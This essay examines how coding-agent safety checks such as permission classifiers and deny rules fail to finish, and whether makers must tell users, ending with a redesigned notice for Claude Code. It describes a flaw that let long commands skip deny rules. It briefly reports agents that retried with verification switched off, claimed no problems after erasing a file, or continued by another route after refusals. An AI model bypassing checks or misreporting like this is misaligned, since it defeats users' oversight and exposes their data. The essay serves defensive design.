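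Returning to manual approval lets someone who may have the missing context decide, but it also replaces the stronger check with the weaker one when the risk is higher. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 89% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 0.9% of harmless ones. About 1 in 100 refused actions is then harmful. Most refusals are false alarms, as Anthropic's explanation implies, but the second column of the table still applies, and there asking costs $432 + *a*. Users may pay closer attention to a prompt that follows several blocks, which would raise *h*.

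Codex instead ends the turn and gives the user a narrower way to intervene. According to OpenAI, the user can select one recent denial and approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking the approval into account, and can still deny it. This seems better for serious actions because the user can supply missing context without bypassing the automated check, though it takes the user more effort when the reviewer was simply wrong.

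### Who pays for checking

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens its classifier uses. It said it planned to do the same the following month for Enterprise customers, its API and the cloud platforms that resell its models. According to the current documentation, separate classifier calls still count towards usage on those accounts, but there are no such calls when the server does the review. Anthropic says that if Claude Code has to use its own classifier for the rest of a session, it shows a notice about the charges on accounts that pay them.

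Other makers divide the cost differently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, automatic review makes extra model calls and can add to a customer's Codex usage, and administrators can restrict the feature. Cursor announced its classifier in *Auto-review Run Mode* and promised no extra cost beyond existing agent usage. Qwen Code sends its checks to the model service the user has already configured, so the user pays that service or supplies the computing power.

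Charging users for each check gives them a reason to turn checks off. Anthropic's change removed that reason for most individual subscribers. However, a maker that pays for the checks saves money by running fewer of them, while the user still bears most of the harm. In the first column, a finished check prevents $4.45 of expected loss. If the maker expected to bear 1% of that loss, through refunds or damage to its reputation, the check would be worth less than 5 cents to it. This incentive is a concern, but it does not show that any maker has cut its checks to save money.

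A maker can also save money without leaving any check incomplete by using a cheaper model. Trębacz and colleagues ran their reviewer on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, and found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and what the user wanted. A weaker reviewer finishes every check and triggers no fallback, but it lowers *m*. Each percentage point lost costs 5 cents per action in the first column and $5 in the second. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code users have been able to choose the model for the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends, so a customer can pay for a stronger check.

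## Deciding whether users must be told

A maker can choose a sensible fallback for incomplete checks and still not tell users about it. A silent trade-off is a decision to give users less protection, without telling them, to save time or money or avoid interruptions. Skipping a slow check on harmless commands, for example, can leave almost everyone better off, and then the only objection is that the maker didn't tell users. Whether that was wrong depends on what the maker ought to tell them, and when.

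### Three duties

A duty not to mislead applies to what the maker has already said. If the maker promises in its documentation that a deny rule always blocks a command, it must make that true or change the documentation. The names of settings and the wording of prompts count too, because users will expect a setting called "deny" to block commands. This duty does not require the maker to disclose anything about a check it has never described.

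A duty to state general limits in advance requires more. Before anyone relies on a check, the maker has to publish what it does not cover, such as commands above a certain length. The maker has to publish this where a buyer or an administrator can find it, and update it whenever the limit changes.

A duty to report each incomplete check requires the tool to give a runtime notice, a message shown or logged when a check is incomplete. Users can learn that a particular command went unchecked only from a runtime notice, but each notice may interrupt them.

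A maker can meet one of these duties and fail another. Claude Code's 50-part prompt reported an incomplete check but misled users about their deny rules. Conversely, documentation can describe a tool's limits accurately without alerting a developer that last night's build hit one.

### The case for telling users

One argument for telling users is based on consent. People who run a coding agent accept the risk its maker has described in return for the agent's help. If the maker then removes part of a safety check without telling them, they face more risk than they agreed to.

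Users' general acceptance that software has faults covers faults the maker doesn't know about, but not a limit that an engineer chose and could describe in a sentence. A maker could argue more plausibly that users would have agreed to the limit if asked, because most of them want a fast tool. This is true of some users. In the earlier example, where 1 action in 10,000 was harmful, finishing a check was worth $4.45 to a company that could lose $50,000. To a hobbyist who could lose $500, it is worth about 4 cents, which is less than the 14 cents of waiting time. The hobbyist should therefore skip the check, while the company should finish it. If the maker makes the same choice for both without telling them, it will be wrong for one of them, and neither can correct it.

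The consent argument does not cover people who never chose the tool, such as customers whose data is on a developer's machine. They have not consented to the risk, whatever the maker tells the developer.

The argument for telling users is stronger when they have written a deny rule, because the maker invited them to rely on such rules by offering the setting. Users who do may drop other precautions, and if the tool then skips the rule, they can end up worse off than if the setting had never existed. A maker that knows the rule may fail should therefore warn them.

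Adversa AI made a version of this argument in April. It pointed out that the flaw affected only developers who had configured deny rules, so the most careful users got a false sense of safety. This is slightly overstated, because a skipped rule gives a developer no less protection than having no rule. Suppose one developer denies the command that deploys to the company's servers and, trusting the rule, leaves the password for those servers on her laptop. A colleague has no such rule and keeps the password elsewhere. If the tool skips the rule, she is exposed and he is not, but only because she left the password on her laptop. The argument is therefore strongest for explicit prohibitions, which people are likely to adjust their habits to, and weak for a check that users have never heard of.

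A more practical argument is that users can often compensate for a gap if they know about it, for example by turning on a sandbox or reviewing the agent's work, and telling them takes the maker little effort. While the April flaw was open, Adversa advised security teams to restrict Claude Code's shell access, watch for unusual outgoing connections and consider pausing the tool in sensitive environments. They could do all of this without repairing Claude Code. The argument fails if the person who gets the warning can't act on it. For example, when an administrator controls the sandbox, a notice may help the administrator a lot but does little for the employee using the tool.

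Economic theory suggests that tools will offer too little protection if their makers don't tell users when a safety check is incomplete. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) described markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers can judge only the average. A seller who offers better goods bears the extra cost, while most of the benefit goes to sellers as a group, so quality tends to fall.

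His used-car example shows that this can stop all sales. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. A buyer values that car at 0.75, which is less than the price. The same happens at any other price, so no cars sell.

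Coding agents do sell, and buyers can judge their speed and the code they write. But Akerlof's model still applies in that sellers gain little from quality that buyers cannot see. In one respect a safety check is harder to judge than a used car, whose owner learns its faults by driving it. A developer can use an agent for a year without discovering that its checks were often incomplete, because on most days there was nothing harmful to catch. Akerlof names guarantees, brand names and licensing as institutions that counteract the problem. A brand name helps because disappointed buyers can go elsewhere, but they won't leave over incomplete checks they don't know about.

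Economists object that rational buyers assume the worst about anything a seller hides, so every seller with something better to report has a reason to report it. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, accept this for fully rational buyers but show that sellers may still hide a feature when many buyers never think about it.

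In their example, a hotel room costs $100 to supply. The hotel advertises it at $80 and recovers the other $20 from extras such as parking and phone calls. A rival could charge $100, make the extras free and explain the trick to everyone. But a guest who understands the trick can avoid the extras at an inconvenience worth $10, which brings the total cost of the original hotel to $90, so the rival wins no customers by explaining. If only a share *α* of guests overlook the extras, competition brings the room price to 100 − 20*α* dollars, and an informed guest's total cost is 110 − 20*α*. That is less than $100 whenever more than half of guests overlook the extras, and in that case no hotel gains by explaining.

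The comparison with safety checks is imperfect, because a hotel collects the parking fees but a maker does not collect what its users lose. The point about rivals still seems to apply. Suppose an agent with shortened checks costs $10 a month less than one with full checks, and an informed user can maintain a sandbox for $5 worth of effort. A rival that publicises the shortened checks would then lead users to keep the cheaper agent and add a sandbox instead of switching.

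Competition does lead makers to disclose some facts, since they have every reason to publish comparisons they win. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model under Codex's automatic review. The evaluation measured successful attacks, though, and Anthropic gave no figure for how often its checks failed to finish.

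### The case for silence

The most familiar argument for not telling users is that a notice helps attackers. Attackers cannot deliberately exploit a gap they don't know about, and a public notice reaches them at the same time as users. If they act on it before users do, the notice could cause more harm than it prevents.

Cryptographers have long designed their systems on the opposite assumption. In *La Cryptographie Militaire*, Kerckhoffs (1883) listed six requirements for a military cipher, the second of which is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. It states that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, code books and machines, not the key, which the correspondents can change. He reasoned that if too many people hold a secret, any battle that one of them fights in may expose it. In *Kerckhoffs’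 Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) extends the idea to security systems in general and argues that every secret is a possible source of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Adversa invoked the principle against Anthropic in April, but misdated it to 1898.

Many people use coding agents, and any of them can test an agent as often as they like. The legal scholar Peter Swire compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he finds that secrecy works best against a first attack and poorly when attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly, as they can with mass-market software. Disclosure helps defenders more when they are numerous outsiders whom nobody can warn privately or order to act. This describes most users of coding agents, though a maker can write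 privately to its corporate customers.

Secrecy therefore protects little when a limit is part of the design. If the tool refuses commands above a certain length, an attacker gains almost nothing by learning that length. If the tool runs longer commands unchecked, publishing the limit is dangerous, but so is the limit itself, and the maker should change it rather than rely on secrecy. However, the exact signals that a classifier looks for could help an attacker without giving ordinary users anything to act on, so by Swire's comparison a maker has good reason to keep them private.

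Kerckhoffs's principle does not by itself create a duty to publish, because a designer can assume that the enemy knows the system and still publish nothing about it. Kerckhoffs went further and wanted the army to adopt only a method that its schools could teach openly.

The principle does not apply to a system with an unrepaired flaw. A cipher that meets Kerckhoffs's requirements stays safe after publication because its security depends on a key that the correspondents can still change. Gantmann and Akhawe note in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the requirement that the key be changeable. An unrepaired flaw has no such key, so every installed copy has the same weakness, and an attacker's ignorance of it may be the only protection until users install a fix.

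Users can take a long time to install a fix. Microsoft released one for a flaw in its SQL Server database in July 2002. The following January, the Slammer worm still infected hundreds of thousands of unpatched machines in less than 15 minutes, according to eWeek's *When to Shed Light* (2003). Kerckhoffs similarly warned against relying on an army to change its cipher keys through a long campaign.

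The danger justifies delaying disclosure and withholding details that would let others reproduce the flaw, but it does not justify indefinite silence. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, argues in *Debating Full Disclosure* that the case for secrecy depends on two false assumptions: that attackers cannot find flaws themselves, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody else knows about. He overstates this, since attackers miss some flaws and companies fix some quietly, but a maker cannot safely rely on either assumption for long. Kerckhoffs described a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry while the head of its cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer read it within hours. During a delay, a maker can at least tell users that deny rules are unreliable in the current version and that they should turn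 on the sandbox, without describing what triggers the flaw.

Makers also have commercial reasons for silence, which Swire separates from security reasons in work summarised by Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, but a security reason weakens as users install the fix, while a wish to avoid embarrassment does not. A maker that is still silent long after nearly everyone has updated is probably not worried about attackers.

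A separate argument is that people do not read notices. Each notice uses some of a user's limited attention, and a user who has dismissed many unimportant messages will probably dismiss the important one too. The high approval rate for permission prompts lends this some support.

Two American law professors make the general case against notices. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) examined laws that require one party to give another standard information before a decision, and found several hundred of them in three US states alone. It concluded that these requirements regularly fail, based on studies of loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

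Part of the problem is overload within a single disclosure. US police warnings about a suspect's rights average 96 words, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a researcher who puts the most that people can process at less than 75. They call the other part of the problem accumulation. Lawmakers consider each disclosure separately, but people have to divide their attention among all of them. The same could easily happen in a coding agent if several engineering teams each added a reasonable message about their own check and nobody was responsible for the total.

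How often a tool tells users about incomplete checks can determine whether telling them saves money. As a rough example, suppose a tool has 10,000 users, each of them meets 20 incomplete checks a year, and each unchecked action has an expected loss of $5. If telling users leads 5% of them to cover the gap completely, it prevents $50,000 of losses a year. Reading one statement of the limit for ten seconds costs each user 28 cents, or $2,800 in total. Reading a notice at every incomplete check costs $56,000, which is more than it saves. This assumes that 5% of users would act either way, but a notice at the right moment might persuade more.

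Other scholars dispute how far the case against disclosure extends. A reviewer in The Regulatory Review (*Defending Disclosure*) accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreaching and ignoring many situations where disclosure seems to work. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts their criticism of disclosures meant to support careful deliberation, but argues that others work by influencing quick, intuitive choices. He cites a study of calorie labels at Starbucks, which cut the calories in the average purchase by 6% even though customers' knowledge of calorie counts did not measurably improve. Bubb wants researchers to test which disclosures work rather than presume against all of them.

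Ben-Shahar and Schneider allow exceptions too. They accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly, as developers do with commands. They also accept that hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seem to have influenced diners and led restaurants to become cleaner. Cleaner restaurants also benefit diners who never look at the grades. Similarly, a maker that has to publish an awkward limit may decide to remove it, which helps users who never read the documentation.

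Ben-Shahar and Schneider are more persuasive when they argue that disclosure drives out better regulation. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) urges policymakers to work out which problems need a substantive response. For an incomplete check, that response is often a safer default. Blocking an unchecked command also protects users who don't read notices, and a maker should not treat a notice as permission to let the command run.

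One could also argue that a general duty to report would have no limit. No analysis can predict everything a command will do, so every check is incomplete in some respect. If makers had to report every gap, they would attach a notice to every action, and the notices would be useless.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider use aspirin to show what can happen under an open-ended duty to disclose. A doctor who must mention whatever a reasonable patient might find significant faces a list of side effects from heartburn to life-threatening allergic reactions. People who are unsure what a rule covers tend to protect themselves by disclosing too much.

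But this shows only that the duty needs a boundary, and the maker's own description of the check can provide one. If a permitted test script deletes a file, Claude Code's check has still done everything Anthropic promised, and there is nothing to report. If Claude Code does not look for a denied command that is written out in the line, it has done less than Anthropic promised. A maker could exploit this boundary by promising very little. If the promise is clear and narrow, users can at least see that they shouldn't depend on the check. A blanket disclaimer on a setting called "deny" probably isn't enough warning, because many users will still expect the setting to deny what they list.

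A warning can help users even when only the maker can repair the software. Users can often guard against a gap themselves, and a fix doesn't protect them until they install it. An automated build may stay on one version for months. A fix also doesn't undo commands that have already run. If a denied command may have sent a password to a stranger in March, the user needs to change the password even if an April release closes the gap. Makers can also argue that a warning only worries users, who can do nothing about the gap, and that engineers' time is better spent on the fix. That argument holds when the gap never reached users, for example because the maker found and closed it in a test version.

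Finally, a notice may alarm or irritate some users so much that they switch the checks off. An imperfect check is better than none, so silence might keep these users safer. Even a few of them could outweigh the notice's benefit to many others. Suppose the tool in the calculation above checks 1,000 actions a year for each user and fails to finish 20 of them. A user who covers the gap avoids $100 of expected losses a year. A user who switches every check off loses $4.45 of protection on each of the other 980 actions, or about $4,360 a year. If 500 users cover the gap, the benefit disappears once 12 others switch their checks off.

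It is unclear how many users would turn off a safety check if they were told it was incomplete. Anthropic reported in August that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses most prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Users remove protection readily, but probably because the prompts interrupt them rather than because they worry about what the checks miss, and stating the limits in the documentation wouldn't interrupt them.

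Bubb's analysis of picture warnings on cigarette packets suggests that being specific can also reduce the danger. The pictures tend to raise people's estimates of the risk of smoking, but only 41.5% of smokers in the survey data he used underestimated that risk. A picture that raises everyone's estimate therefore moves the other 58.5% further from the truth, whereas an accurate figure can correct errors in both directions. Likewise, telling users that one check did not finish is less likely to mislead them than a general warning that the tool is unsafe. Withholding facts to keep users calm is also hard to limit to minor gaps, because a maker could use the same reasoning to hide any fault that might reduce confidence in its product.

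### Which arguments bear on which duty

| Argument | Not to mislead | State limits in advance | Report each incomplete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | For | For | Little bearing, if the user already accepted the limit |
| Reliance | Strongly for | For | For, where the user wrote the rule |
| Users can cover the gap | For | For | For, if the user can act at that moment |
| Hidden quality | For | Strongly for | Little bearing, because buyers choose beforehand |
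| Notices help attackers | Excuses a short delay | Excuses a delay and withheld details | Excuses withheld details |
| People ignore notices | No bearing | Weakly against | Strongly against frequent notices |
| Every check is incomplete | No bearing | Against listing everything | Strongly against reporting everything |
| Only the maker can repair it | No bearing | Weakly against | Weakly against |
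| Users may switch checks off | No bearing | Weakly against | Against notices that interrupt |

The case for silence barely weakens the duty not to mislead. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider direct their criticism at requirements that go beyond the rules against fraud. The hard case is an unrepaired flaw that makes a sentence in the documentation false. Correcting the sentence may help attackers find the flaw, but users will keep relying on the false statement until the maker corrects it. It seems defensible to leave the sentence uncorrected for a few days while engineers finish a fix, but not for months.

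Stating limits in advance takes little effort, and it can work even if most users never read the statement. Administrators and reviewers can read it for them, much as Gabaix and Laibson expect consumer magazines to expose hidden prices. Getting toolmakers to state the limits well is harder. Gabaix and Laibson write that "Nobody yet knows how to compel transparency," and a toolmaker could comply with a disclosure rule by placing an important limit where hardly anyone will look.

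The arguments for and against telling users conflict most over whether to report every incomplete check. In some cases users rely on the check and could act on a warning, which favours telling them. But their attention is limited, which counts against telling them every time.

### A test for reporting a gap

Telling the user about a gap can prevent an expected loss of *r* × *u* × *p* × *L*, where *r* is the chance that the user was relying on the check, *u* is the share of the loss the user could still prevent after a notice, *p* is the chance that the gap leads to the loss, through an attack or by accident, and *L* is the size of the loss. If this exceeds the value of the attention the notice takes, about 28 cents for ten seconds, the tool should show the notice to a person. Otherwise a log entry or a line in the documentation is enough, because neither takes up anyone's time until they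 look for it.

Anyone estimating *p* should assume that attackers know about the gap, since they may learn of it without the maker's help. *L* should include losses to other people, such as the user's customers. Courts ask a related question when they decide whether an omitted fact was material. The test covers only whether to report each incomplete check, so a low result does not excuse a false promise.

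The values below are invented, and they describe three different gaps.

| Gap | *r* | *u* | *p* | *L* | Loss a notice can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ignores a deny rule | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/100 | $50,000 | $225 |
| The tool skips a style check | 0.5 | 1 | 1/5 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| A classifier outage blocks a nightly build | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | $20 | $16 |

The tool should report the ignored deny rule at once. The user has explicitly forbidden the command and is probably relying on the rule, and an attacker may be able to choose when the gap occurs. A notice would be justified even if *p* were much lower, because at 1 in 10,000 it could still prevent $2.25 of expected loss. The tool should hold or block the command until the user has seen the notice, because once the command has run, the user may only be able to limit the damage. If the tool does not detect that it has skipped the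 rule, it can't report anything, so its maker should tell users when it learns of the fault. Even then, users can check their records and replace any passwords that the command might have exposed.

The style check might be a hook that blocks badly formatted code. If it fails to run, someone will probably notice the formatting later and fix it in a few seconds, so a log entry is enough. But if the same hook also stops developers from publishing passwords in their code, *L* may be thousands of dollars, and the tool should tell the user about the failure even if the hook is called a style check.

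In the outage, the tool blocks every action that needs the classifier, so work is left undone and someone may mistake the build for a tested one. If the outage blocks 60 actions and the developer gets a separate notice for each, reading them all costs $16.80, slightly more than the $16 they could save. Reading one summary costs 28 cents. The tool should also mark the run as failed so no later step treats it as a success.

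If a tool instead let actions run during the outage, the possible loss would rise to $50,000, but *u* would fall almost to zero because nobody would see a notice until morning. The formula would give a notice little value despite the much greater danger. A low result can therefore mean either that the gap is harmless or that a notice would come too late to help. In the second case, the tool should block the action.

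## Writing a notice that users can act on

A notice prevents a loss only if someone reads it and can act on it. The closest evidence on whether people do comes from studies of permission prompts. The results are discouraging for prompts in general but more hopeful for well-designed ones.

### How people respond to prompts

The main catch rates in the earlier cost comparison come from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

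The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, so asking a person to review the commands it approved would have added very little.

Testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may not account for the whole drop, because people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

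In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan concerns what the user wants, and rejecting one is an ordinary way to ask for changes. The contrast suggests that people engage with questions they can answer from their own knowledge, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic sells the classifier and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake, or more careful because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. None of the prompts included a notice that a check was incomplete, so the 13.6%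 figure applies better to ordinary prompts than to unusual warnings.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the next day that confirmation fatigue is real and that he accepted auto mode as the better solution. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting hostile instructions.

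Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but people who choose different modes may also do different work.

People refused far more often in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 people who answered a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far, and spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

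Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and no participant had to answer more than 18. More than a third of the actions went too far, so participants often had reason to refuse. Their answers depended heavily on the action, with 88% approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% approving the public post. People may be fairly good at judging consequences they understand but bad at judging shell commands.

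People did not become stricter when they were asked to approve fewer actions. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten to them. These participants approved 46% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. A toolmaker therefore can't assume that users will read prompts more carefully just because they see fewer of them.

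Developers say they read permission requests selectively. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. Developers are therefore more likely to pay attention to a notice about an incomplete check if it looks unexpected.

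General warnings about danger are less promising. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not, and the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Most respondents were already worried about unsafe commands, so they would learn little from a message that a command "may be unsafe".

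Older research on browsers also found that the design of a warning matters a lot. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70.2% of Chrome's security certificate warnings. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested consent dialogs on 80,000 users of a privacy tool and found that the more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. So users will probably treat a notice as an ordinary permission prompt if it looks like one.

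### What better prompts show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contents of a prompt matter. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four prompt designs and judged 12 actions by an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the full invoices.

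| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

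Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per design, the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

The most detailed prompt also took twice as long as the shortest and led people to refuse a few more harmless actions. At the earlier values of $100 an hour and $20 for lost work, the extra time and refusals cost about $1.64 per prompt. Fewer unsafe approvals would save $1.54 per prompt if 1 action in 10,000 were harmful and $154 if 1 in 100 were. A maker should therefore reserve the detailed format for unusual cases, such as an incomplete check that an attacker could have caused.

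Prompts for coding agents often lack this information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files for their paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically or had grown tired of prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt showed a script that also checked that the file existed and searched it afterwards. A prompt can show every command, as this one did, and still be hard to judge. The counts are not rates, because public reports overrepresent dramatic failures.

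People also need something specific to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign. Participants were often highly confident while missing the defects, partly because they ran only generic checks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. "Look for `npm publish` in this command" is therefore better advice than "Review this command carefully" because it gives the user a task they can finish.

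### The contents of a notice

The first line should identify what the tool did not check, because many people read little else. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents focus on the file in a request and 25.2% on the command or title. The line should also specify how much the tool skipped, since "part of this command" and "all of this command" call for different responses. These details help only if the dialog is accurate, and some approval dialogs have named the wrong file.

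Users should be able to tell a missing result from a good or bad one. The monitoring software that Hossain and colleagues built returns "allowed", "violation", or, when its records are incomplete, "unknown". In a test with 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions, it returned "unknown" for six of the harmful ones and two of the harmless ones. Those numbers are small, but they don't support treating "unknown" as probably safe.

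The notice should quote the rule that the tool did not apply. Hossain and colleagues show the user's restriction word for word so that people don't have to rely on memory. If there are dozens of rules, the notice can give the number and link to the list. It should also identify who set each rule, because an employee may be allowed to change their own rule but not the company's.

The user then needs to know whether the command has run and what will happen if they do nothing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether the user can undo an action. That information would often matter, since users could not fully undo the damage in 40% of the 180 reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether it was reversible. If an unchecked command has already run, the notice should list what to inspect or replace.

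Finally, the notice should offer ways to reduce the risk, such as retrying the check, dividing the command into shorter ones or turning on the sandbox. It should not offer an option to turn off future prompts. In the Codex example, the user could turn off further prompts for the editing program that the script used, which would have approved far more than a one-word change.

A refusal also needs a clear scope. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that Codex stopped asking after the developer had refused several requests, and continued by another route. The developer could not tell whether the new route was consistent with those refusals. A notice can avoid this confusion by offering separate options for refusing one command and for ruling out the whole approach.

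The software that runs the check should write the notice, not the model whose action is being checked. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that reported no problems immediately after erasing a file. The agent still needs its own message that the command did not run, and that the agent may split the work into steps the tool can check but may not bypass the check. Otherwise, an agent can respond as one did in a real case described by Anthropic, where it retried with an option that skipped verification after a pre-release check failed.

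The notice can be short. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Anthropic tells terminal users in a single line that auto mode isn't their organisation's default and which keys switch to it.

### When to block and explain

Prompting someone about an action they have already refused reopens a decision they thought was final. Yan's study gives some idea of the effect. Before the simulated day, a group of 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. Their "never" rules automatically blocked 31 actions that went too far. When an "ask" rule prompted participants about an action that went too far, they approved it 66.8% of the time.

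If a fault had turned those 31 refusals into prompts, about 21 of the actions would have run at the same approval rate. The true number would probably be lower, since people who choose "never" presumably feel more strongly, but even at half that rate, about ten would have run. When a tool cannot apply a deny rule, it should therefore block the action and explain why.

Blocking is also better when the user can't practically do the missing check. Nobody can reliably compare 51 commands with a list of rules in the few seconds people usually spend on a prompt. Blocking is better, too, when an administrator set the rule.

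A tool that blocks every uncertain action loses useful work. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor incomplete records and made it block every "unknown", the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. They suggest sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. This works if the person has that evidence. For example, if Claude Code cannot determine which folder a log file will end up in, the user may know, so the tool can ask about that folder instead of asking for general permission to proceed.

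### How other software reports what it did not scan

File services have dealt with incomplete checks for years. Google Drive doesn't scan files larger than 100 MB for viruses. Before a user downloads one, Google shows the file's name and size, explains that the file is too large to scan, and asks whether to download it anyway. The notice makes clear that the file wasn't scanned and why, but it doesn't help the user decide whether to download it.

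Gmail's warning about encrypted attachments, which Google cannot scan, is more useful. It advises people not to download the attachment unless they know the sender and are confident the message is legitimate. Recipients can often judge that better than Google can. Company administrators can also send such messages from untrusted senders to spam or quarantine, so employees don't each have to decide.

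ClamAV, a free virus scanner that many mail servers use, has a riskier default. According to its help text, it skips files above a size limit and assumes they are clean. An administrator can turn on a setting that reports these files as exceeding the limit, but someone who doesn't know about the setting may see the same "OK" for a skipped file as for a scanned one. This is close to a silent trade-off, although the documentation discloses it.

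Code scanners usually report gaps in a summary. Semgrep, which searches source code for security flaws, ends each scan with a count of the files it skipped because of their size or the user's settings, and of those it could only partly analyse. A more detailed output mode lists the files. One summary for hundreds of files is quick to read, and a developer who sees an important file on the list can scan it separately.

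A coding agent can use the same kind of summary, but it can safely warn and continue in fewer cases. A user can see a warning about an unscanned attachment before opening it, whereas an unchecked command takes effect as soon as it runs.

### The April prompt, rewritten for a person

The prompt that Adversa AI reproduced in April read, "Command splits into 51 subcommands, too many to safety-check individually," followed by "Do you want to proceed?"

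Suppose the user has a deny rule against `npm publish`, which releases a software package to the public, and the user's company has one against `git push`, which uploads code. If Claude Code has not checked either rule, a better notice would be:

> **Claude Code did not run this command because it could not check your deny rules.**
>
> The command has 51 parts and the limit is 50, so Claude Code checked none of them.
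>
> It did not apply these rules: `npm publish` (yours), `git push` (your company's).
>
> If you do nothing, the command will not run.
>
> 1. Have the agent split the command so that Claude Code can check every part
> 2. Show the full command
> 3. Stop, and tell the agent not to try another way

The new first line begins with the outcome and the missing protection instead of a count of subcommands. A user who reads only that line learns that the command has not run and that the problem concerns their deny rules. The second line now states how much went unchecked and omits the ambiguous word "individually".

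The third line lets the user compare the command with the actual rules and shows that the company set one of them. An employee who believes the company's rule is wrong can raise it with an administrator but can't waive it from this screen.

The largest change is the removal of the question, which let the user answer "yes" and run the command despite the rules. A user who wants to publish the package can instead change their own rule, which takes longer but makes the decision deliberate. The fourth line makes clear what happens if the user walks away.

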